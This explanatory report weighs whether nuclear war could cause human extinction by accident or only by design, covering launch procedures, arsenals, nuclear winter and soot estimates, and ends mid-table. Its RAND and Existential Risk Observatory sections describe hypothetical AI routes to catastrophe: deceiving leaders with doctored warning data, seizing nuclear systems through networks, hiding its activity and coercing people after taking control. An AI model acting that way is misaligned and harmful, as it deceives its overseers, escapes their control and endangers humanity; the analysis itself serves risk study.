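# Could nuclear war cause human extinction by accident, or only by design?

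## What counts as accidental, deliberate and extinction-level

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons, which get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. It has happened once, at the end of the Second World War, when the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombs immediately killed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress called for. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

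Early fears of nuclear war centred on blast, heat and fallout, the radioactive material that falls to the ground after an explosion. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists working separately described another danger, nuclear winter. Burning cities give off soot, which absorbs sunlight. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could darken and cool the planet for years and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting.

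The theory of nuclear winter raised the possibility that a war between a few states could cause human extinction, and people still disagree about whether that could happen unintentionally. Some think only a deliberate attempt could come close. Others think ordinary war plans might cause extinction as a by-product, and still others think the danger is in what happens to the survivors afterwards.

### Two meanings of "accident"

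"Accident" can describe how a war begins, as when a government fires because of a false alarm. It can also describe how people die, as when famine kills the citizens of a neutral country that was not a target in any war plan. The start of the war and the deaths can each be accidental or deliberate, regardless of the other. The table gives one hypothetical example of each combination.

| | Someone meant to kill people far beyond the targets | Nobody meant to kill people beyond the targets |
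|---|---|---|
| **Someone meant to start the war** | A regime sets out to destroy humanity and explodes devices designed to spread radioactive material worldwide. | A government orders a surprise strike on an enemy's missile silos and air bases. Smoke from the fires dims the sun, and famine follows in neutral countries. |
| **Nobody meant to start the war** | A state has built a device to contaminate the planet if an enemy ever attacks, and a faulty sensor sets it off. | Leaders take a false alarm for a real attack and fire at the supposed attacker's bases. The fires bring on the same famine. |

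The left-hand column requires someone who wants deaths on a scale that serves no ordinary war aim. The argument about soot belongs to the right-hand column, where the physics is the same in both rows. According to the National Academies, the effects of a nuclear strike depend on the number and timing of the explosions, the targets and their surroundings, the explosive yield and the height of burst. Motive is not on that list, so the way a war starts can matter to the climate only by changing one of those factors, for example if a war begun by mistake stopped after fewer explosions.

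### Four kinds of unintended start

In this report, an unintended start means that a nuclear war begins without a considered decision to begin one. This can happen in four ways. In an accidental launch, a technical fault or human error launches a weapon without an order. In an unauthorised launch, people or software without legal authority fire a weapon, as when a missile crew acts on its own. In a mistaken launch, leaders order the launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. In inadvertent escalation, which is usually slower, a crisis or conventional war leads to nuclear use through steps that nobody intended to have that result.

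The safeguards against these are uneven. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the "always/never" rule that governs American NC3, the people and systems that detect attacks, advise leaders and carry launch orders. The weapons must always work when the president orders a launch, and they must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. The "never" half covers accidental and unauthorised launch, but a mistaken launch in response to an attack that did not exist would break neither half, because the order would be genuine and the equipment could work as designed.

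In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) trace part of the risk of inadvertent escalation to missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A state under attack from such a missile has trouble telling which kind of warhead it carries. A state that bombs its enemy's launchers in a conventional war may hit part of the enemy's nuclear force and provoke the nuclear response it was trying to avoid. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field such missiles. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional.

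This category has no sharp boundary, because someone usually has to order the first nuclear strike, and a leader who gives that order after calm thought has started a nuclear war deliberately, whatever led up to it. The term fits best when each side takes steps that it considers limited but the other side sees as more serious.

### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Extinction means that no surviving human population could continue the species. Global catastrophe is a much wider category that covers any disaster that kills a large part of humanity or does grave damage across most of the world. Collapse of civilisation means governments, industry, power grids and long-distance trade break down over most of the world and stay down for a long time. A war could cause a global catastrophe without causing collapse, or cause both without causing extinction.

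The gap between these outcomes is larger than the percentages suggest. The world has about eight billion people. A war that killed half of them would be the worst event in recorded history and would leave four billion. If 99% died, 80 million would remain. Even at 99.99% mortality the sum is

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000 survivors,

roughly the population of a large city. Whether 800,000 people could carry on the species would depend on where they were and what they had. Gathered in a few regions where crops still grew, they might. Scattered in bands of a few dozen with nothing to eat, they might not. An extinction-level effect therefore has to do more than kill nearly everyone. It has to reach the last viable groups, wherever they live, or leave them unable to recover.

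### The nine arsenals and the treaties

At the start of 2026, the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads. Around 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The breakdown below comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has updated with figures for 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

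| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | perhaps 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

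The American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe, and the Indian figure represents the few warheads that a single submarine may occasionally carry. All of these figures are estimates, because governments keep the true numbers secret and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high operational alert, on ballistic missiles that crews could fire at short notice. Nearly all of them are Russian or American. These weapons matter most for a mistaken launch, because people would have more time to find out that an alarm was false if the warheads were in storage.

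The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen a long way from its peak of about 70,300 in 1986, mostly in the 1990s. It still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026. China added about 20 in that time, and the US Department of Defense predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 by 2030.

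No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of Russia and the United States, since New START expired in February 2026. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. It did not cover reserve warheads or shorter-range weapons, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down, and by December 2026 no negotiations on a replacement had begun, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

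Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, remains in force, but its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed over other regional disputes.

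### From sensor to launch

A US response to an attack would begin when infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's engines, within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile.

The next stage is assessment, in which the warning system combines data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not show up in the other. The official term for this is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Detection and tracking are partly automatic, but human operators still interpret the data and judge whether the threat is real, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

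If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers describe the possible attack and explain the options, but the president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service states that a launch order needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, although officers must refuse an illegal one. A military aide keeps the options near the president in a satchel called the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. With enough time, the president could ask for a different plan.

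To order a nuclear launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon war room listens to the president's conference and starts preparing the order before he has finished, former missile launch officer Bruce Blair said in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. By his account, checking the codes takes seconds, and the message, which is shorter than a tweet, goes straight to submarine, bomber and missile crews in a couple of minutes.

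Missile crews carry out the last step of a launch. At the Cold War missile site now run by the National Park Service, two officers would hear a coded message over a speaker, verify that it was authentic and take two launch keys from a locked red safe. Both members of a crew must still turn their keys and switches at the same moment, which counts as one "launch vote". According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a missile needs votes from two separate crews, so no single crew can fire it. These checks are strong protection against an unauthorised launch, but they do very little to prevent a mistaken one, because crews who verify an order have no way to confirm that the attack that prompted it is real.

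A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A president can also order the first use of nuclear weapons when no attack is under way. The sequence then starts at the conference, and the ten-minute limit does not apply.

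Less is public about other countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2017 that a Russian decision to use nuclear weapons probably needs the agreement of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. If so, two other people could stop one person's mistake, though all three might be looking at the same false warning. China differs most clearly in keeping the great majority of its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, so people would have to bring the two together before a launch. This may be changing. Kristensen and Korda cite American assessments that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and may mount warheads on some mobile missiles during exercises. China is also developing an early-warning system.

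### Targets, heights of burst and launch on warning

Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and command posts, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and economy. The two can overlap in practice because many ports, airfields and headquarters are in or beside cities.

In an airburst, the weapon explodes high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground. The explosion spreads blast and heat over a wide area and can start many fires. In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground and sucks up soil, which falls back as heavy local fallout. Attackers would favour surface bursts against buried or hardened targets such as missile silos, and airbursts against cities, so the choice of target affects the relative amounts of fallout and soot from fires.

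Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. Its appeal is that missiles leave their silos before they can be destroyed. One incoming missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, which pressures leaders to launch early. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States keeps launch on warning as an option and is always ready to carry it out if the president orders it.

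Critics want the United States to give up the option of launching quickly on warning of an attack. They argue that it received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a president without this option would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option reply that the president is already free to wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. American submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, so waiting is less risky for the United States than for a country that relied only on missiles in silos.

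## Three views on whether extinction would need intent

Checks on a launch order affect how a nuclear war begins. Once warheads explode, the number of deaths depends on what burns, where the fallout lands and who still has food. Researchers disagree about how high that number could be, and their views fall roughly into three groups.

On the intent view, nuclear weapons could cause extinction only if someone sought it, and probably not even then. On the by-product view, a war fought under ordinary plans could kill nearly everyone through the soot it produced, whatever anyone intended. On the indirect view, a nuclear war would leave survivors but make extinction more likely later. Some people hold more than one of these views, since a person might think that no war could kill everyone outright and still worry about what would happen to the survivors over the following centuries.

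### The RAND report

The most systematic case for the intent view is in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that helped shape American nuclear strategy in the Cold War. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered pathogens or a deliberately overheated climate.

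In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explained that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They also set aside every outcome short of extinction, including the collapse of society. An AI in command of every warhead on Earth could do no more damage with them than people could, so any limit on that damage applies to human wars too.

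The RAND team described three routes from AI to nuclear use, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately build AI into its nuclear decision-making. AI might deceive the people who hold launch authority, either with "soft" disinformation about an enemy's politics and plans or with "hard" disinformation such as doctored technical data. Or AI might take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer networks. A launch ordered because doctored data convinced a president that missiles were on the way would be a mistake, while a launch by AI itself would be unauthorised.

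The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the methods they studied:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch equipment or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

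The last item is on the list because even a very deadly attack would probably miss some isolated communities, and an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to hunt for them after the power stations had stopped. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thought that developers could plausibly create one with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". On the intent view, then, the intent could belong to an AI whose developers never wanted it to have that aim.

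Vermeer imagined an AI that could launch every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. He argued that people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to hit everyone directly. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would make less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would probably survive, and he thought that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

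The comparison with the dinosaurs is the weakest of these reasons. Humans might die out in a disaster milder than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, or they might survive one just as bad, since they can store food and build shelters. Human extinction would depend on how much soot it takes for the last farming and fishing communities to fail, and the fate of the dinosaurs is a poor guide to that.

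The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction by pathogens. They accepted that factories could produce enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable, which might refute their hypothesis, although they did not see clearly what AI would add. For all three methods, they concluded that extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even then the actor would face severe constraints. In the magazine, Vermeer wrote more bluntly that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

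### How much land the blasts could cover

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, reached a similar conclusion without bringing in AI. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he considered a war in which powers such as the United States, Russia and China used their entire arsenals, and put the chance of extinction below 1%. Of blast, radiation and climate effects, he thought only the climate effects were even remotely capable of causing extinction.

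The argument about blast is simple arithmetic. Suppose that every warhead has a yield of one megaton, equal to a million tonnes of TNT. Ladish used a blast area of 155 square kilometres for such a weapon, a circle about seven kilometres in radius within which the pressure wave knocks down most houses. Suppose also that everyone inside the circle dies, that every weapon works and that no two circles overlap. With the 12,187 warheads that existed at the start of 2026, the total is

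12,187 × 155 km² ≈ 1.9 million km².

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so the share is

1.9 million ÷ 149 million ≈ 1.3%.

Each of those assumptions makes the result too high. Many people would survive in the outer part of the circle, and the world total includes retired warheads. Ladish thought the average yield was probably closer to 100 kilotons, a tenth of a megaton. The area that suffers a given level of blast damage grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 100-kiloton weapon would flatten about 33 square kilometres. All the warheads together would then flatten about 0.4 million square kilometres, or 0.3% of the land. Covering all the land would take about 960,000 one-megaton warheads, nearly 80 times as many as exist.

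People live close together, however, so the share of land understates the share of people who could die. Ladish tried to allow for this by comparing the blast area with the world's urban area, but he mistakenly took urban area to be 2% of the planet's whole surface, including the oceans (510 million square kilometres). Two per cent of the land is about 3 million square kilometres, less than a third of his figure. One-megaton warheads could therefore flatten more than 60% of the world's urban area if someone spread them over every continent for that purpose, while 100-kiloton warheads could flatten about 14%. Ladish's conclusion still holds, because well over a billion people live in the countryside, but his margin of safety was smaller than he thought.

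He argued that radiation would not kill everyone either, because fallout would be patchy and would decay to survivable levels within weeks. He also argued that some people would live through even a severe nuclear winter, that the best-known models probably exaggerate the amount of soot, and that military planners know about the danger to the climate and can choose targets with it in mind. He had spoken to American officials responsible for such planning and found them well aware of it.

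The point about planners is hard to check because war plans are secret. Ladish wrote that, as far as outsiders know, American plans still include cities in some circumstances. American planners also have no control over what Russia targets, and fires would have the same effect on the climate whichever side's weapons started them.

Ladish's estimate applies only to present arsenals, as he agreed in discussion with readers of his essay. When the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, the same generous calculation would have given 7% of the Earth's land, several times the area of all its cities. A new arms race or new weapon designs could undo part of his argument.

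### The by-product view and self-assured destruction

People who hold the by-product view can agree that no government wants human extinction. They argue that smoke from burning cities would darken the sky whatever governments intended.

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the atmospheric scientist Owen Brian Toon and three other scientists set out the theory of nuclear winter in the journal *Science*. In a second paper in the same issue, Sagan, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and many colleagues wrote that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. Their scenario was a war between the superpowers, fought with the weapons of the time, in which nobody was trying to kill everyone.

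In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Tegmark (2015) describes the world's nuclear arsenals as a single device with two dials, one for its explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off in a given year. He argues that its builders got both wrong, because they misjudged a war's effects by overlooking nuclear winter for about four decades and made an accidental war far too likely.

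That history is the best evidence for the by-product view. From 1945 until the early 1980s, governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and made detailed plans to use them without knowing about nuclear winter, which may be their deadliest effect. If the theory of nuclear winter is right, a war in 1975 could have starved people on every continent, even though the governments fighting it would have neither intended nor expected this.

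In 2012 Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock named the idea self-assured destruction. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because the other could always strike back. Robock and Toon argued that an attacker could destroy itself even without retaliation. As Tegmark explains it, if one superpower fired its whole arsenal at the other, smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

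A leader who believed this would have a selfish reason never to order a large attack on cities. The belief would do less to prevent a mistaken launch, because a president who thinks hundreds of warheads are already on their way may assume that the cities will burn anyway and see little extra harm in firing back.

Tegmark acknowledges that the predictions are uncertain, above all about how much smoke the fires would make and how high it would rise. He concludes that nobody has grounds to say that present arsenals are small enough to guarantee the survival of most humans. Because this conclusion is about most humans, it leaves open whether everyone could die.

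Steven Starr of Physicians for Social Responsibility goes further. In *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he writes that after a war fought with the American and Russian weapons that are ready for launch, temperatures in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia would fall below freezing every day for one to three years. Most people would starve, and the rest would have to live in a poisoned and radioactive environment. He suggests that leaders do not want the public to see their arsenals as "a self-destruct mechanism for the human race".

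Yet Starr also concedes that it is debatable whether nuclear winter could cause extinction. He calls the debate over whether anyone would survive academic and unwinnable, and thinks people can understand the danger without settling it. That is reasonable if the aim is to abolish nuclear weapons, since the death of most of humanity is reason enough. But his essay supports the claim that nearly everyone would die, and further evidence is needed to show that no one would survive.

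### Ellsberg's doomsday machine

Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans as an analyst at RAND before he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled seeing official estimates in 1961 that the American war plan would kill about 600 million people. Many of them would have been in allied and neutral countries downwind of the targets. The planners kept the plan knowing it would kill these people, though they had no wish to.

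The book's title refers to a thought experiment by Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, who imagined a device that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Ellsberg charged that the United States and Russia had in effect built such a device. Each keeps large forces ready to launch at short notice, with plans that would set many cities on fire, and the atmosphere would spread the soot around the world. Ellsberg thought it made little difference that no one had designed the whole system to destroy all human life.

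The comparison is imperfect, because Kahn's device would go off by itself, whereas American weapons still need an order from the president. Kahn's device would also kill everyone, which Ellsberg did not expect of a real war. In interviews about the book, he said that perhaps 1% of people would survive, which today would be 80 million. The comparison works best on motive. Ellsberg had seen officials approve a plan that would kill enormous numbers of people for no military purpose, so it is hard to argue that a war would stay within sensible limits just because no sensible person would want to exceed them.

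The by-product view has also reached mainstream medicine. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked 17 global threats to health. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reported that nuclear war was among those that could end humanity this century. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* reports that such threats form the top tier of the ranking.

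Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports that the commission's estimates for nuclear war range from no deaths, if there is no war, to extinction through the fighting and the famine that follows. The outcome depends on the scale of the conflict, and the commission expects famine to affect countries far from the fighting. The range, which is based on the judgements of nuclear experts and forecasters, is weak evidence against RAND's view because it includes nearly every possible outcome.

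The commission counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, while Vermeer, at RAND, thinks a few thousand could revive the species. They could therefore disagree about whether a war had caused extinction, but only if it killed all but about one person in 1.6 million.

### The indirect view

On the indirect view, counting the survivors a few years after a war is too early to rule out extinction. Although a population of eight billion can survive losing a hundred million people to a plague, a much smaller disaster might wipe out a population of a hundred thousand that is short of food and medicine and living in a few places.

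The RAND team concedes much of this. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, they write that the collapse of society and a drastic fall in population would leave people less resilient to later natural catastrophes, and that there could be "a high risk of extinction" even if a viable population survived the war. Their main finding, that nuclear weapons are unlikely to cause extinction, therefore covers only the war and its immediate effects.

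Some people who dismiss direct extinction have similar worries. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that nuclear war should not be a priority as a direct extinction risk, but thought the essay underrated the damage to civilisation. A war that wrecked today's nuclear powers could end international cooperation and endanger liberal democracy. It could also lead to the release of other weapons, such as biological ones, after the defences against them had broken down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same reasoning to disasters that AI might cause, and counts the ability to recover among the factors that determine a disaster's severity.

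A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that in any year there is a probability *q* of a disaster that would finish off the survivors, and that they need *T* years to recover. The chance that such a disaster comes before they have recovered is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

If recovery takes 1,000 years, the chance over that period is about 9.5% when the yearly probability, *q*, is one in 10,000, and about 0.1% when it is one in a million. The whole argument depends on the value of *q*, which nobody knows.

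There is some reason to think that the extinction risk from natural disasters is low. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were few people, with no medicine and no stored grain. If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a trillion. The record makes the risk look lower than it should, though, because nobody would be here to examine it if the species had died out. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds in *Extinction of the human species* that any estimate of the risk of human extinction is deeply uncertain, because extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

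Survivors of a nuclear war would also differ from early humans. Many would lack the skills to live without modern supplies, and they would begin in a damaged climate. They might inherit stocks of weapons or pathogens, a danger early humans never faced. But without working laboratories and factories, they would struggle to create new dangers of this kind. They would have books, tools, metal and seeds, which should shorten the recovery. The indirect view is plausible if it claims only that the risk would rise. It is much harder to show that the risk would be high, and the argument does not support RAND's phrase "a high risk".

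If the indirect view is right, a nuclear war that started by mistake could lead to extinction even if it left millions alive. The surviving communities could die out later, for instance in a drought 200 years after the war, and whether the war began with a plan or a false alarm would make little difference.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, answered RAND's report a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its argument is about humans losing control to AI and does not rely on natural disasters striking the survivors.

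The Observatory thinks RAND used the wrong test when it asked whether AI could kill everyone directly. Those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, because they only need to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million, and the country then surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had gained control in this way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

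It also criticises RAND for choosing three ways to kill people without giving a reason why an advanced AI would keep to them, which meant RAND was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself. It adds that the full report expresses more concern than the magazine article. Of the three routes to nuclear use, RAND treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and discounted them as extinction threats only because it judged "a single nuclear winter" unlikely to kill everyone.

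The reply is persuasive about AI in general. If extinction can come in stages, showing that no single blow would kill everyone is less conclusive than RAND suggests. A nuclear strike, or the threat of one, could be an early stage. But Rotterdam is a weaker example than the Observatory intends. The German army had already been fighting its way across the Netherlands for four days when the bombs fell, so the 0.01% leaves out most of the force that led to the surrender. The Dutch were also surrendering to an enemy who wanted to govern them, and people who expected to be killed anyway would have had less reason to stop fighting.

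The reply also does not remove the need for intent. The Observatory writes that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", so someone or something still has to want that result, or at least pursue a goal that leads to it. The argument makes deliberate extinction look easier, which counts against RAND's claim that the constraints are severe. But it does not show how a nuclear war could kill everyone without anyone intending it.

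One reader objected that losing control would not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory had changed the terms of the argument. The objection is fair for nuclear weapons. An AI may think of methods that never occurred to RAND, but intelligence does not increase the energy in a warhead or the amount of fuel in a city. The Observatory's better answer is that an AI in control would have plenty of time to build more weapons, and RAND's limit applies only to existing ones.

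### Does "nobody would intend it" mean "nobody could do it by accident"?

The intent view can sound more convincing than it is because two arguments for it resemble each other. One is that extinction will not happen by accident because no government would want to kill everyone, including its own people. This does not follow, because actions can have effects that nobody intended, as when gases from refrigerators and spray cans thinned the ozone layer. If soot from burning cities can kill people on the far side of the world, it can do so even if the attacker wants to spare them.

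The other argument begins with physical limits. Imagine the deadliest attack that anyone could carry out with the world's present weapons, with every target chosen to kill as many people as possible. If that attack would leave a population able to continue the species, then so would any other war with the same weapons, because no war can be worse than the worst one. This argument is sound. It works for probabilities too:

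P(extinction from any given war) ≤ P(extinction from the deadliest possible attack).

If the chance on the right is 1%, the chance for an accidental war cannot be higher than 1%. This limit covers deaths from the war and its effects on the climate, but not a later disaster that kills the survivors.

The deadliest attack is hard to identify because an attacker would favour airbursts to produce the most soot but surface bursts to produce the most local fallout. Vermeer considered both dangers and judged that they would "most likely" fall short of causing extinction, so he did not rule it out.

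Everything then depends on how the deadliest possible attack compares with an ordinary war plan.

| The deadliest possible attack | An ordinary full-scale war | What follows for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a viable population | Leaves a viable population | No nuclear war could cause it directly, whatever anyone intended |
| Kills everyone | Leaves a viable population | Someone would have to seek it |
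| Kills everyone | Kills everyone | A false alarm could be enough |

RAND concluded that extinction would need an actor who seeks it, which implies that only a specially designed attack could kill everyone. The team's reasons point to a stronger conclusion. If all the warheads on Earth are too few, even an actor who wanted extinction could not cause it with them alone, so the condition about intent is redundant for nuclear weapons. It matters more for greenhouse gases, where the team thought that extinction was physically possible but that nobody could make enough of the gases without meaning to.

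Much recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about whether starting a war requires intent, which is a separate question from whether extinction does. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could help trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. They may well be right, and RAND may also be right that such a war would leave survivors.

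### Where the views part

The three views differ on five questions of fact. They differ less on motives than they seem to, because hardly anyone on any side thinks a government is planning to cause human extinction.

1. How much soot would a nuclear war put in the stratosphere? Robock, Toon and Starr expect enough to stop most farming for years. Ladish doubts that so much would get there, and if he is right the by-product view loses its main cause of death.
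2. Could fallout kill everyone? Vermeer and Ladish think that present arsenals could not do it. Weapons built to spread lasting contamination are a separate case, and one in which someone's intent would matter a great deal.
3. Would anyone survive the cold and the famine? The intent view needs only a few thousand people in the right places. For the indirect view, it also matters what condition they would be in and how long they would take to recover.
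4. How could a nuclear war start by mistake, and how likely is that? Tegmark's guess is that an accident, including a misunderstanding, is the most likely way for one to begin. RAND's argument about survivors would hold even if he were right, but the by-product view becomes far more alarming if mistakes are likely.
5. Would a war begun by mistake be smaller than one begun on purpose? If leaders would discover the error and stop after a few explosions, accidental extinction is very unlikely even with high estimates of soot. If one mistaken launch would set off the full war plans on both sides, the climate effects could be as bad as those of a war that someone chose.

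## How much soot a nuclear war would put in the stratosphere

Depending on their assumptions, published studies estimate that the same 100 explosions over cities would put anywhere from almost no soot to several teragrams in the stratosphere. Most of the disagreement is about how much there is to burn in a city, how much soot the fires would make, and how high the smoke would rise. Scientists disagree much less about how the soot would affect the climate. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) reports broad agreement that a large amount of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet.

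### From explosion to cooling

About 35% of the energy of a nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere goes into heat radiation, according to the National Academies. The pulse from a 100-kiloton airburst lasts about three seconds and can start fires some four kilometres away. Most of the heat arrives before the blast wave, which can blow out flames but can also start new fires by breaking gas pipes and electrical equipment. Such indirect causes probably started more than half of the fires at Hiroshima.

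Separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot rising air pulls in wind from every side. This wind stops the fire from spreading, but almost everything inside the burning area is consumed. The standard American handbook on weapon effects lists four conditions for a firestorm: at least 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, fire in half of the buildings at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. Hiroshima had about 39 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, and Hamburg, where conventional bombs started a firestorm in 1943, had about 156. Without these conditions, a city may still burn in a conflagration, a fire whose front moves with the wind.

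Many cities would have too little fuel for a firestorm. A 1991 survey cited by the National Academies found that American cities averaged 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, with industrial districts reaching 44. Some estimates for city centres run into the hundreds. A study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reported that even before the theory of nuclear winter, some experts thought firestorms unlikely in American or Soviet cities because there was too little to burn.

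Soot forms when fuel burns incompletely, and the amount varies widely with the fuel. Burning a kilogram of forest produces about half a gram of soot, and burning a kilogram of building produces about eight grams. Oil burned at sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill produced 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a strike on a refinery could produce far more soot than the refinery's area suggests.

As the hot smoke rises, it cools and the water vapour in it condenses. Condensation releases heat, which can push the smoke several kilometres higher, but it also produces rain that washes some of the soot out. Smoke that stops low in the atmosphere lasts about a week.

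Smoke that gets close to the stratosphere can rise the rest of the way by itself. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it, a process called self-lofting. In the stratosphere, above the rain, the tiny particles spread around the world and take years to sink. Oceans change temperature more slowly than land, so some of the cooling caused by the soot could outlast it.

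### One sum, two answers

The whole chain up to the stratosphere comes down to a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = explosions × burned area × fuel per area × share burned × soot yield × share reaching the stratosphere

Suppose 100 weapons of 20 kilotons each, slightly larger than the Hiroshima bomb, explode in the air over cities. This is close to the war between India and Pakistan that several research groups have modelled. The National Academies estimate that one such weapon could ignite about 13.3 square kilometres. The table gives the soot for two kinds of city and for missile silos in open country.

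| | Fuel-rich city | Fuel-poor city | Silos in grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Burned area for each | 13.3 km² | 13.3 km² | 13.3 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 160 kg | 9.1 kg | 0.53 kg |
| Share burned | 100% | 50% | 81% |
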